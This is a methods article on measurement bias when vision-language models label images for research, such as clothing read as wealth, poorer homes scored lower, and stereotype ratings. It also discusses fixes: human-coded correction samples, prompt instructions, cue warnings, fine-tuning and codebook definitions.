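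The best setup was right only 61% of the time, and it used the transcripts alone, so a visual shortcut can't be the cause. The best setup with pictures also gave a result in the wrong direction, but it wasn't quite significant. On a second task, sorting TikTok videos into 18 topics, the setups that combined pictures and transcripts were right 82% to 83% of the time. One of them still put the share of "funny videos" at 10.7%, when the true figure was 5.0%, although its estimates were close for topics such as basketball and dogs.

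A researcher also can't rely on a careful choice of model or prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong statistical conclusions about text. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and neither high accuracy nor careful prompting prevented it. By choosing among the models and prompts tested, someone could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), also about text, reports that different models can err in opposite directions, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse the finding without changing the analysis.

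### Agreement between models and human raters

Researchers usually defend automated labels by showing they agree with human ones. An overall agreement figure can mislead, because models may agree with people much more on some categories than on others.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to check AI-generated images for stereotypes. Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each image showed a particular stereotype, such as that movers are men. Twelve volunteers rated 300 of the images on the same scale, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Across those 300, the models' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.76 and 0.78.

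For race, gender, profession and age, which Dai and colleagues call visually legible, the correlation was 0.84 for both models. For the remaining categories, which include religion, nationality and socioeconomic status, it was 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma-4. For socioeconomic status alone, it was 0.42 for Qwen3-VL and 0.71 for Gemma-4, but those figures come from only 18 images of six scenes, too few to show which model judges it better.

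Dai and colleagues point out that people also agreed less with one another on some of the harder categories. That doesn't explain much of the drop. The scores of two volunteers correlated at 0.67 on average for the legible categories and 0.61 for the others. Averaging twelve people removes most of their individual noise, and by the standard Spearman-Brown formula the reliability of the average in the harder categories is about

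$$\frac{12 \times 0.61}{1 + 11 \times 0.61} \approx 0.95$$

A model that judged the images as the volunteers did on average could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.97. The models seem to have judged these images differently from people.

One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. When asked how strongly it showed a gender stereotype, the volunteers gave it an average of 0.42, and both models gave it 4. Dai and colleagues think the models treated the trophies as a strongly masculine cue, even though the person pictured was a woman.

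The volunteers were students from the researchers' own group, and they rated stereotypes in generated images, not anyone's wealth. The correlations therefore don't show how well a model will match people on perceived wealth. An annotator has reason to measure that separately, because the correlations are mostly about gender, race and profession.

### Correct ratings without the right cues

Even when a model's label matches the human one, the model may have used a cue that will fail elsewhere. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, tried to detect this in personality ratings. They gave 27 models 1,104 short videos of people talking and asked them to rate each speaker's Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, on a five-point scale. They also asked the models roughly five multiple-choice questions per video about specific behaviour, such as when the speaker's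 expression changed or what a hand was doing at a given moment.

Kang and colleagues looked at the videos for which a model got at least half of the personality ratings right. On average, the model answered fewer than half of the questions about behaviour correctly in 51.3% of these videos, a share they call the prejudice rate. The rate averaged about 14.5% for the three best models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and was 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini, so the overall average is a poor guide to the strongest models.

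"Prejudice" is also a stronger word than the test supports. Some questions require the model to say when a small facial movement happens or to find a gesture in a small part of the frame. A model could notice someone's warm smile, rate them as agreeable because of it, and still fail to say at which second the smile began. The rate also closely follows how well each model does on these questions in general. It shows that the model couldn't reliably identify the relevant behaviour, but not that it relied on clothes or facial shape instead.

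The ratings treated as correct are also a problem, because they come from crowd workers' first impressions of the videos, not from a personality test. If the crowd workers thought that well-dressed speakers were more conscientious, a model that made the same assumption would score as correct, and comparing its ratings with theirs couldn't reveal the shortcut.

### When the picture isn't part of the question

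The studies above asked models to judge an image or the person in it. A 2025 experiment tested whether a person's appearance affects a task that isn't about the person. The researcher generated 4,000 short lecture excerpts and placed each one on four pictures of a teacher: a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man. Framing, pose, clothing and classroom were as similar as possible. GPT-4o then rated each excerpt from 1 to 10 on clarity, student engagement, organisation and teaching effectiveness. The prompt asked it to evaluate the excerpt and didn't mention the teacher.

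The words were identical, so the ratings should have been the same for all four pictures, but they differed significantly in 18 of 32 comparisons. Excerpts shown with white teachers usually scored higher. Excerpts shown with women scored higher on some criteria for third-grade lessons, while those shown with men scored higher on all four criteria for graduate mathematics. There were no significant differences for graduate literature.

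The differences were small. The largest gap between men and women in graduate mathematics was about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale. A gap that size would hardly matter for one lecture, but a researcher comparing thousands of lectures by men and women could find it statistically significant and mistake it for a real difference in quality.

Each combination of race and gender had only one picture, so something else about a picture could have affected the ratings. That is less plausible for the gender results, because a clearer or more pleasant picture should have had the same advantage in every subject. Limiting the question to the text didn't keep the picture from affecting the answer, but the experiment didn't test whether an explicit instruction to ignore the teacher would have.

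### Photographs of poorer homes

Differential error can also affect labels that involve no judgement about a person. In an early example, *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) tested CLIP, a caption-matching model from 2021, on the Dollar Street collection. Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of household items and everyday activities from homes in 63 countries. It also records each household's income, so the researchers could compare CLIP's scores with actual incomes.

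They measured how well each photograph matched a caption naming its subject. The average score was 0.233 for the poorest quarter of the images and 0.256 for the richest. This small difference had large effects when they used CLIP to search the collection. For each subject, they took as many of the top-scoring images as there were correct ones, which missed 86.5% of the correct images from the poorest quarter. For toilet paper, the search found 86.5% of the images from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest.

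Some of these low scores are reasonable. Poorer households in the collection use leaves, grass or newspaper as toilet paper, and a photograph of a leaf is a poor match for the words "toilet paper". But a researcher who used the search to study how people live would have missed most of the poorest homes.

CLIP's scores also affected which images later models were trained on. LAION's creators used a minimum CLIP score of 0.30 to judge whether an image in their collection of captioned images matched its caption. If photographs of poorer homes score lower for the same quality of caption, this filter removes more of them, leaving fewer to train the next model. Nwatu and colleagues didn't measure how many such photographs LAION lost. Their results can't be used to estimate the number, because even the richest homes in their test averaged less than 0.30 with the version of CLIP used for these figures.

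The problem also appears outside caption matching. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, to identify rooms in about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs without people. It was right 43% of the time for countries with low human development and 91% for those with very high development. It also gave vague answers such as "room" more often for the less developed countries (37% against 5%). Someone who used these labels to count kitchens would find fewer in poor countries even if every home had one. CLIP and GPT-4V are now old, and newer models may have a smaller gap between countries, but an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show whether they do.

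### Correcting the result with a human-coded sample

A researcher doesn't need a perfect model to get a correct comparison. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, combines the model's labels for the whole collection with human labels for a random sample. In its simplest form, it replaces each of the model's labels with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

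Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for photograph $i$ (1 for wealthy, 0 for not wealthy) and $Y_i$ is the human label. $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the photograph and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the photograph is sampled for human coding. The formula keeps the model's label for every photograph outside the sample, and for those in the sample it adds the human label minus the model's label, divided by the sampling probability. If people code one photograph in ten, each difference is multiplied by ten because it also represents nine uncoded photographs.

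The correction works on average however biased the model is. A photograph enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected value of its corrected label is

$$\pi_i\left(\hat{Y}_i + \frac{Y_i - \hat{Y}_i}{\pi_i}\right) + (1 - \pi_i)\,\hat{Y}_i = Y_i$$

In the two-group example, the model labels 460 of the 1,000 people in group A as wealthy. Suppose coders who know the truth check 100 people from each group, and each sample matches its group exactly. In group A's sample, the model labels 46 people as wealthy and the coders label 20. The corrected total for group A is 460 + (20 − 46)/0.1 = 200, which is the true number. The same correction for group B gives 220 + (20 − 22)/0.1 = 200, so the false gap between the groups disappears.

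The corrected values make sense only as part of an average or a regression. If the model labels a man wealthy and the coder disagrees, his corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, which is meaningless as a description of him. But the correction still has to be made photograph by photograph, because the two groups need different amounts of it. The model overstates wealth by 14 points on average across both groups. If a researcher subtracted 14 points from each group's figure, the results would be 32% and 8%, and the false gap of 24 points would remain.

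Egami and colleagues' full method replaces $\hat{Y}_i$ with a prediction from a second statistical model, which learns from the coded sample how the human label depends on the vision-language model's label and on other known facts about the photograph. This second model affects how precise the result is. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, give a formula for the confidence interval of the simple version. For group A, the interval is about ±13 points, compared with ±8 from the 100 human labels alone. The simple correction is less precise than using only the human labels because, in this example, the vision-language model's labels contain no information about who is wealthy and only add noise. The second statistical model would learn to give them no weight.

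With the better model, which mislabels only one in five of the non-wealthy people in suits, the interval for group A narrows to about ±6 points, roughly what 150 human labels would give without a model. The model therefore saves some human work, but it doesn't make 100 human labels as informative as 1,000.

Results on real data are similar. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, an older language model labelled texts as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 human labels, the correction removed the bias, and the intervals contained the true share in 96% of trials. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

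In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the method to photographs, including protest pictures, images shared on Twitter in the Black Lives Matter movement and news photographs of migrant caravans. Zhu and Gligorić report that the uncorrected confidence intervals were unreliable even when 90% of the labels were accurate, and that a few hundred human labels were enough to correct them.

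Zhu and Gligorić used a closely related correction on the *Friends* clips. The corrected intervals contained the value from the human labels for all three sentiments, so the analysis no longer gave a false answer. But all three intervals also included zero, so it missed the two effects that were significant in the full set of human labels. Detecting them would have required more human labels in the correction.

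The researcher has to know each person's probability of being sampled, which isn't possible if photographs are chosen because they look difficult. The probabilities can differ. A researcher who suspects that suits are the problem could code 20% of the people in suits and 5% of everyone else, and the formula would weight them accordingly. But no one's probability can be zero, because coders who never saw people without suits would never find the wealthy people among them whom the model missed.

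### Coders who share the stereotype

The correction moves the result towards what the human coders say, so it can be no better than their labels. Suppose the coders also treat suits as evidence and label 50% of the people in suits and 5% of everyone else as wealthy. The corrected estimates will then be centred on

$$\text{Group A: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

$$\text{Group B: } 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

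The false gap is still 18 points, but it now has a confidence interval that looks trustworthy. Coding more photographs would narrow the interval without correcting the gap. This is a realistic concern because participants in Gouda-Vossos and colleagues' experiments estimated much higher earnings for people in business attire. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels and that these may be unobtainable in some settings.

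Careful coders can also produce wrong labels if the codebook is incomplete. Halterman and Keith show this with the word "protest". One widely used codebook requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, while another counts riots as protests, so coders who follow them faithfully will label the same news report differently. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction removed the bias from an incomplete definition. Their work concerns text and definitions, not stereotypes, but a codebook that lists "wealthy" without defining it leaves coders to rely on whatever they associate with wealth.

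If a study measures actual wealth, the human labels in the sample have to come from survey answers or financial records, because the method can't correct the estimate without them. If it measures perceived wealth, the coders should resemble the observers the study is about, and a few research assistants from one university may not.

The method also doesn't help with decisions about individuals. It can correct an estimate of how many applicants are wealthy, or of how strongly a label is related to gender, but an employer or lender who uses the model's label for one applicant is still using the uncorrected label, including any effect the applicant's suit had on it.

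## Telling the model which cues to ignore

An annotator who finds that a model treats suits as evidence of wealth can tell it not to in the prompt. Unlike a statistical correction, this can change the label of an individual photograph. In published tests, these instructions often reduced a model's reliance on misleading cues but rarely removed it, and with some models they had no clear effect or made things worse. None of the tests below measured judgements of a person's wealth.

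### Where an instruction can act

In most current designs, an instruction comes too late to keep information about a suit out of the visual tokens. But the tokens' vectors change as they pass through the language model's layers. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the prompt's text affects those changes.

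The experiments used small versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and put the question before the image. The order matters because each token can use information only from the tokens before it. An instruction after the photograph can still influence the answer, but it can't alter the visual tokens.

Most of the images showed two or three coloured shapes. The researchers asked questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" and trained a simple classifier to predict, from an object's visual tokens alone, whether the question was about that object. The classifier did no better than chance in the model's early layers, but its accuracy rose in the middle and later ones. When the text was empty or only listed shapes, it stayed at chance in every layer. So the visual tokens came to encode which object the question was about.

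To test whether the model uses this marker, the researchers isolated it as a vector and added it to the wrong object. In one image with a single green shape, they added it to a blue cross, and the model counted two green shapes. With Qwen, such changes flipped about 60% of the correct answers on counting questions and nearly all on the other two kinds of question. The marker also worked on 100 ordinary photographs.

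The text also changed how strongly the visual tokens represented particular features. For each shape or colour $a$, Song and colleagues computed a direction

$$v_a = \bar{h}_a - \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}_a$ is the average vector for objects with that feature and $\bar{h}$ is the average for all objects. They then measured how far an object's tokens pointed in that direction. An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the shape and barely affected the colour, while an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. When the researchers froze the tokens of the relevant object partway through the model, it became less confident in the right answer, so these changes do contribute to the answer.

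An instruction about clothing might work similarly, but the experiments covered simple objects and told the models what to focus on, not what to ignore. Focusing on shape didn't erase the colour. An instruction to ignore a suit also has to mention the suit, and it's unclear whether that would weaken or strengthen the model's representation of it. One result weakly suggests that negation is harder. For two of the three kinds of question, the method worked poorly in InternVL3 until the researchers dropped negated questions such as "How many not circle shapes?" from the data they used to isolate the marker.

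### Instructions to ignore clothing

No published annotation project appears to have found a model labelling professional attire as wealth, corrected the error in the prompt, and reported agreement with human coders before and after. The closest controlled test is part of Lee's necklace experiment, which measured the price of an object.

Lee repeated the price question with an instruction to disregard clothing and setting. The table shows the ratio of each model's estimate for the picture with a blazer to its estimate for the picture in the recycling yard. The last column is the ratio with the instruction divided by the ratio without it, so a value below 1 means the instruction reduced the effect.

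| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.32 | 2.58 | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91) |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.14 (0.90 to 1.45) |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.76 (0.45 to 1.32) |
| Kimi K3 | 3.57 | 3.02 | 0.85 (0.50 to 1.42) |

Only Claude's reduction is statistically clear. With the instruction, Claude still priced the necklace 158% higher in the blazer picture, down from 232%. The intervals for Grok and Kimi are so wide that the instruction could have worked as well on them as on Claude, or not at all. GPT-5.6's interval rules out a reduction as large as Claude's. Some of the remaining price difference may come from lighting or pose, which the instruction didn't mention.

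The instruction had the side effect of making GPT-4o less likely to refuse to price the necklace in the yard picture. The model refused in at least 9 of 10 sessions without the instruction and only once with it. In an annotation project, a change like this would affect which photographs get labels, so a researcher who compares two prompts should also compare the model's refusals under each.

Asking a model whether clothes affected its answer is a poor substitute for testing whether they did. After Lee revealed the true price, Claude answered in all 24 sessions that a different outfit would have changed its estimate. GPT-5.6 gave that answer in 69% of sessions and GPT-4o in 18%. Lee treats these answers as admissions, not as measurements of what the models relied on.

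For a study of actual wealth, an instruction about attire could look like this. It is an illustration, and its effect is untested:

> Do not use clothing when you choose the wealth label. Professional clothing, such as a suit, tie or blazer, is not evidence that a person is wealthy, because people also wear it for work, in court or at an interview, and worn or casual clothing is not evidence that a person is poor. Choose the label you would give if you could see only the rest of the photograph.

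The instruction covers worn clothes because they had a larger effect than business clothes in Kolli and colleagues' tests. It may leave the model with little evidence to use, since the face and background are hardly better signs of someone's finances. It would also be wrong for a study of perceived wealth.

To test the instruction, a researcher could run the model with and without it on the same human-coded photographs. Suppose it corrects $b$ labels and spoils $c$ labels that were right before. A standard test for paired data (McNemar's) uses

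$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

If the instruction corrected 40 of 500 labels and made 15 others wrong, agreement with the coders would rise by 5 percentage points and $z$ would be about 3.4, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The researcher should choose the wording on one set of photographs and test it on another, because the best of ten wordings will seem more effective on the photographs used to choose it than it really is. Each group should also be checked separately, since a partial fix can improve one group's estimate and worsen another's.

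### Warning the model about unnamed cues

An annotator who doesn't know which cues mislead a model can use a cue warning to ask the model to find them itself. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested such a warning on SpuriVerse, their collection of 124 correlations that lead models to wrong answers.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and which visible features were responsible. This produced 1,717 candidates, of which human reviewers accepted 194.

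A plausible explanation of an error may still be wrong, so Yang and colleagues tested 194 candidate explanations with generated images. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even when the sun is visible. For each candidate, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 candidates for which at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

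With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model that was right 80% of the time on both sets would show a gap that large by chance in about 8% of cases, and any of three models could produce one for each candidate. A few of the 124 may therefore be false positives, but chance alone would have produced far fewer than 124 out of 194.

Most of the correlations aren't social. In 37% of them, the most eye-catching object misleads the model, and in 33%, the model is misled by an object that usually accompanies something else, such as ski poles that make a walker look like a skier. Ski poles and suits are both cues that are often right but fail in a particular picture. But a viewer can see that the person with ski poles is walking, while a portrait of a poor man in a suit may not show that he is poor.

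The researchers tested 15 models on the 124 original images, and all of them did worse than random guessing, which would be right 40.7% of the time. The best scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Yang and colleagues then compared three prompts on three of the models. They asked for only the answer in the direct prompt and for reasoning first in the step-by-step prompt. In the cue warning, they told the model that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without using them. The generated images in the table are the ones that contain the misleading feature.

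| Model | Prompt | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | Cue warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Direct | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Cue warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
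| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Direct | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Cue warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The cue warning also makes the model write before it answers, which could help by itself. The step-by-step prompt controls for this, and the warning beat it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the original images. The warning had little effect on ordinary images, so it didn't simply push the models away from the obvious answer every time.

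GPT-4o appeared to improve the most, but its result is the hardest to interpret because the researchers chose the original images from those it had got wrong. It would have scored 0% if it had repeated its earlier answers, so almost any prompt change that altered those answers would have raised its score. Random guessing would have scored 40.7%, about what GPT-4o achieved with the warning. The results for Llama and Qwen are better evidence because the researchers didn't select the images from those models' errors. With the warning, each model got 17 or 18 more of the 124 images right, but still scored only 9 to 11 percentage points above chance.

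The baselines also vary within the paper. With a direct prompt in the main evaluation, Llama scored 42.6% on the generated images and Qwen scored 79.8% on ordinary images. Their baselines in this comparison were 29.8% and 70.2%. Against the main evaluation's baselines, the warning would have raised Llama's score on the generated images by about 10 points instead of 23 and lowered Qwen's score on ordinary images by about 8. The two sets of baselines are much closer for the original images, so the improvements there are more reliable.

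Whether a warning is worthwhile also depends on how often misleading cues occur. If it raises accuracy by $g$ points on misleading images and lowers it by $l$ points on the rest, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of misleading images is greater than

$$\frac{l}{g + l}$$

GPT-4o gained 25.8 points and lost 1.9, which gives a threshold of about 7%. The small loss could be noise, in which case the threshold would be lower. Prompts that target a known and frequent error, such as the one about suits, are more likely to pass the threshold than a general warning attached to every image.

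### Fine-tuning on misleading images

Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. They split the 124 correlations so that the test images contained only ones the model hadn't seen in training, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table shows accuracy on the original images for the unseen correlations, and on ordinary images.

| Training images | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary |
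|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original misleading images | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the generated images had a far larger effect than the cue warning. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on unseen correlations but fell by 14 points on ordinary images. By the same calculation as for the cue warning, this training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 24% of images are misleading. Adding ordinary images to the training data lowers that threshold to about 19%.

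Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue and considering the whole scene. They also take the models' worse performance on ordinary images as a sign that they normally rely heavily on shortcuts. But the models may have learned only to avoid the tempting answer, which is wrong in every misleading training example. Avoiding it is enough to get a two-option question right, and many of the questions must have fewer than four options, since random guessing is right more than 25% of the time.

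A model that had learned only to avoid the tempting answer would probably have done much worse on ordinary images, where that answer is usually correct. The model may have learned some of this strategy and some of the intended skill. For wealth, avoiding the tempting answer would mean labeling people in suits as poor, which is no improvement. The training data would need to show wealthy and poor people in the same kinds of clothes.

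### General appeals to fairness

Some instructions appeal to a principle without mentioning a particular error. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) tested five such instructions as part of a much larger study. The study used 171,000 generated images of people at work, grouped into sets whose images differed only in the person's visible race, gender or physical characteristics such as age and body type. Five open models and GPT-4o wrote more than 57 million responses about the images.

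Most responses were harmless, but some were extremely offensive, and images of obese people drew many of the worst. One model, BakLLaVA, rated the job performance of obese men at 3.4 out of 10 on average and that of thin men at 8.8. (For most groups, the models' ratings showed no meaningful differences.)

To compare the written responses within a set of images, the researchers used a program that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. For a set $c$, their measure is

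$$\mathrm{MaxToxicity}_c = \max_{g} t_{c,g} - \min_{g} t_{c,g}$$

where $t_{c,g}$ is the toxicity of the response to the image of group $g$. If a model's keywords for a thin accountant score 0.05 and its keywords for an obese one score 0.45, and the other groups fall in between, the result is 0.40. The measure doesn't show which group drew the worst text, and a model that insulted everyone equally would score zero.

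The researchers then added each of the five instructions to a prompt that asked for five keywords to describe the person. One instruction was that people should not be judged by their race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. The table shows the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity, the level that the worst tenth of cases exceed, for images that varied body type, age, tattoos and gender. Negative changes are improvements.

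| Model | No instruction | Change with the instruction on physical characteristics | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | +0.05 | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.42 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

Of the 25 combinations of model and instruction, 15 reduced the gap, nine increased it and one left it unchanged. The instruction that cut LLaVA 13B's gap from 0.39 to 0.18 increased LLaVA-Gemma's by 0.08. Howard and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model at 2 billion parameters, may be too weak to follow several instructions at once. One small model isn't enough to establish that, and all five open models are now old. The effects also varied with the question and with the characteristics that differed between the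 images, so an instruction that worked in one task may not work in another.

If these biases come largely from associations with words, a written instruction could plausibly counteract them. Howard and colleagues tested the language models on which the five open models were built, replacing the images with written descriptions of details such as the person's body type and occupation. The toxicity gaps of each language model correlated with those of its vision-language version at 0.50 to 0.77, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show that an instruction will work.

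### Constraints on generated portraits

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) studied the reverse link, from wealth to appearance. They asked three image generators for portraits of people in 210 occupations, each from a "high income family" or a "low income family". GPT-5 mini then rated the skin tone in 2,515 usable portraits on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

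All three generators produced lighter skin for high incomes. About 96% of the high-income portraits were in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% of the low-income ones. Half of the prompts also included extra constraints, and with them the average skin-tone gap between income levels fell from 1.65 to 1.43 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 Image-mini, and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok 2 Image.

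The confidence interval for this reduction includes zero for each generator. However, the gap shrank for all three, and if the generators count as independent tests, the combined estimate is a reduction of about 0.22 steps, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.37. The constraints therefore probably reduced the gap, but only by about 15%.

These results provide little evidence about whether instructions against bias work, because the constraints didn't mention skin tone or stereotypes. They required a neutral expression, a plain background, photorealism, no makeup and no other people. The prompt still specified the family's income, without telling the generator that income shouldn't affect skin tone. The study does suggest that constraining other features of a picture leaves most of a stereotype in place.

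The rating method could also have affected the size of the gap. GPT-5 mini based its ratings on the whole portrait, and the constraints didn't hold the person's clothes constant. If the low-income portraits showed worn clothes, and GPT-5 mini associates worn clothes with darker skin, its ratings would exaggerate the gap. Maurya and colleagues found that its ratings of real photographs were closer to the reference labels than those of 60 human annotators, but that check didn't vary the clothes. Rating only a crop of the face would remove most of this problem.

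### Naming the cue or appealing to fairness

We can't tell from these studies whether specific instructions work better than general ones, because the studies used different models and measured different things (correct answers, toxicity and prices). The cue warning helped all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, whereas the fairness instructions had mixed results, but neither kind named a specific cue. The instruction that did name clothing and setting clearly helped only one of Lee's four models.

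There is still a good argument for naming the suit as a cue to ignore. The fairness instruction about physical characteristics doesn't mention clothing, so a model could follow it perfectly and still label everyone in a suit wealthy. A request to find spurious features may also fail, because the model may not treat the suit as one. An instruction that names suits makes clear what the annotator wants.

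A list of cues to ignore covers only those the annotator thought of. A model that has stopped using the suit might rely more on a watch, an office background or the person's face. The annotator could add those to the list, but a small model may find a long list of prohibitions harder to follow, and if the annotator keeps adding cues, the list will eventually exclude everything in the photograph.

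A direct comparison of instructions would take little work, since the images from StylisticBias are already public. A researcher could show a model the same people in business and casual clothes and ask about their wealth under four conditions: no instruction, an appeal to fairness, a request to find misleading cues, and an instruction to ignore clothing. The effect of each instruction would be how much it narrows the gap between the model's answers for the two outfits. Repeating the test with edited faces and backgrounds would show whether the model had started relying on those cues instead.

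## Changing the question: definitions, a "cannot tell" answer and reasoning

A prompt that tells a model to ignore a person's suit still asks whether the person is wealthy, but an annotator can change that question. If the prompt asks only about visible things, the model doesn't have to infer wealth from the suit, but the annotator no longer gets a direct label for wealth. Offering "cannot tell" as an answer works with some models and has little effect on others. Asking for reasoning has mixed effects, and in several tests it made models less likely to answer "cannot tell".

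### Asking only about what is visible

A codebook for a study of dress might contain the following rule, which is an untested illustration:

> Record the clothing visible on the main person: business suit or blazer; work uniform; everyday clothes; torn or heavily worn clothes; cannot tell. Use "cannot tell" if less than half of the upper body is visible. Do not infer occupation, income or wealth.

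The suit is now the right thing to look at, so relying on it is no longer a shortcut. If the researcher later counts everyone in a suit as wealthy, the error returns, but in the analysis, where readers can see it and survey data can test it. A study of perceived wealth would lose information this way, because observers respond to a person's whole appearance rather than to a list of garments.

The best large test of codebook rules concerns climate images, not people's wealth. Prasse and colleagues compared how well six vision-language models and 15 CLIP-type models labelled five dimensions of each image: animals, climate action (such as protests), consequences of climate change, setting, and type of image. Social scientists had labelled the 1,038 images in one test set. The other test set had 50,000 images from a larger collection, with machine-made labels that crowd workers had checked.

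Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best on every dimension. Its accuracy on the larger set, with all categories weighted equally, ranged from 61% for setting to 76% for animals. The best CLIP-type models scored between 41% and 60%.

The best prompt depended on the dimension. For image type, a bare list of categories worked best. The other four dimensions benefited from explanations and examples, and climate action also benefited from a definition of the dimension itself. The gain was largest for consequences, at a reported 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of the effect is clear, but the true gain may be 0.03, because the paper gives another difference as 0.3 to 0.8 in one passage and 0.03 to 0.08 in another.

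Some errors involve things a photograph can't show. The model labelled 24% of the images of sea level rise as floods. Water in a street is visible, but its cause usually isn't. Similarly, a photograph can show a person's suit but not their bank balance. A longer definition won't help much with categories like these. Setting is about as visible as anything in a photograph, but it still had the lowest accuracy. Its categories included "other setting" and "no setting", and broad categories of this kind were among the most frequent confusions in every dimension.

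### When the totals can be trusted

Prasse and colleagues argue that a model's labels can recover trends across a whole collection even when many individual labels are wrong. To test this, they compared the model's totals with the human-checked ones. One of their measures is total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |\hat{p}_c - p_c|$$

where $p_c$ is the true share of images in category $c$ and $\hat{p}_c$ is the share the model reports. It equals the smallest share of images that would have to change category for the totals to match.

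| Dimension | Accuracy, large set | Total variation, large set | Total variation, expert-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 76% | 2% | 2% |
| Climate action | 70% | 40% | 11% |
| Consequences | 67% | 46% | 39% |
| Setting | 61% | 44% | 11% |
| Type of image | 67% | 9% | 5% |

The claim holds up fairly well for type of image, but not for climate action, consequences or setting in the large set. Prasse and colleagues advise more caution and a human-checked sample for dimensions whose totals diverge like this.

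Even the 2% for animals is large for such a rare category. Only about 6% of the checked images contain animals, so 2% of all images is equivalent to about a third of those. The total variation can stay low even when the labels for a rare category are badly wrong. The model also found at least 74% of the true cases of protest, sustainable energy and rising temperatures, but only 14% of its labels for one of these categories were correct. For that category, it therefore reported more than five times as many cases as there were (0.74 / 0.14 ≈ 5.3).

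The test set isn't a representative sample of the collection, either. The researchers chose 45,000 of the 50,000 test images to cover the collection's variety and only 5,000 at random. They also scored the models only on labels that the checkers had confirmed, which may have removed some of the hardest images.

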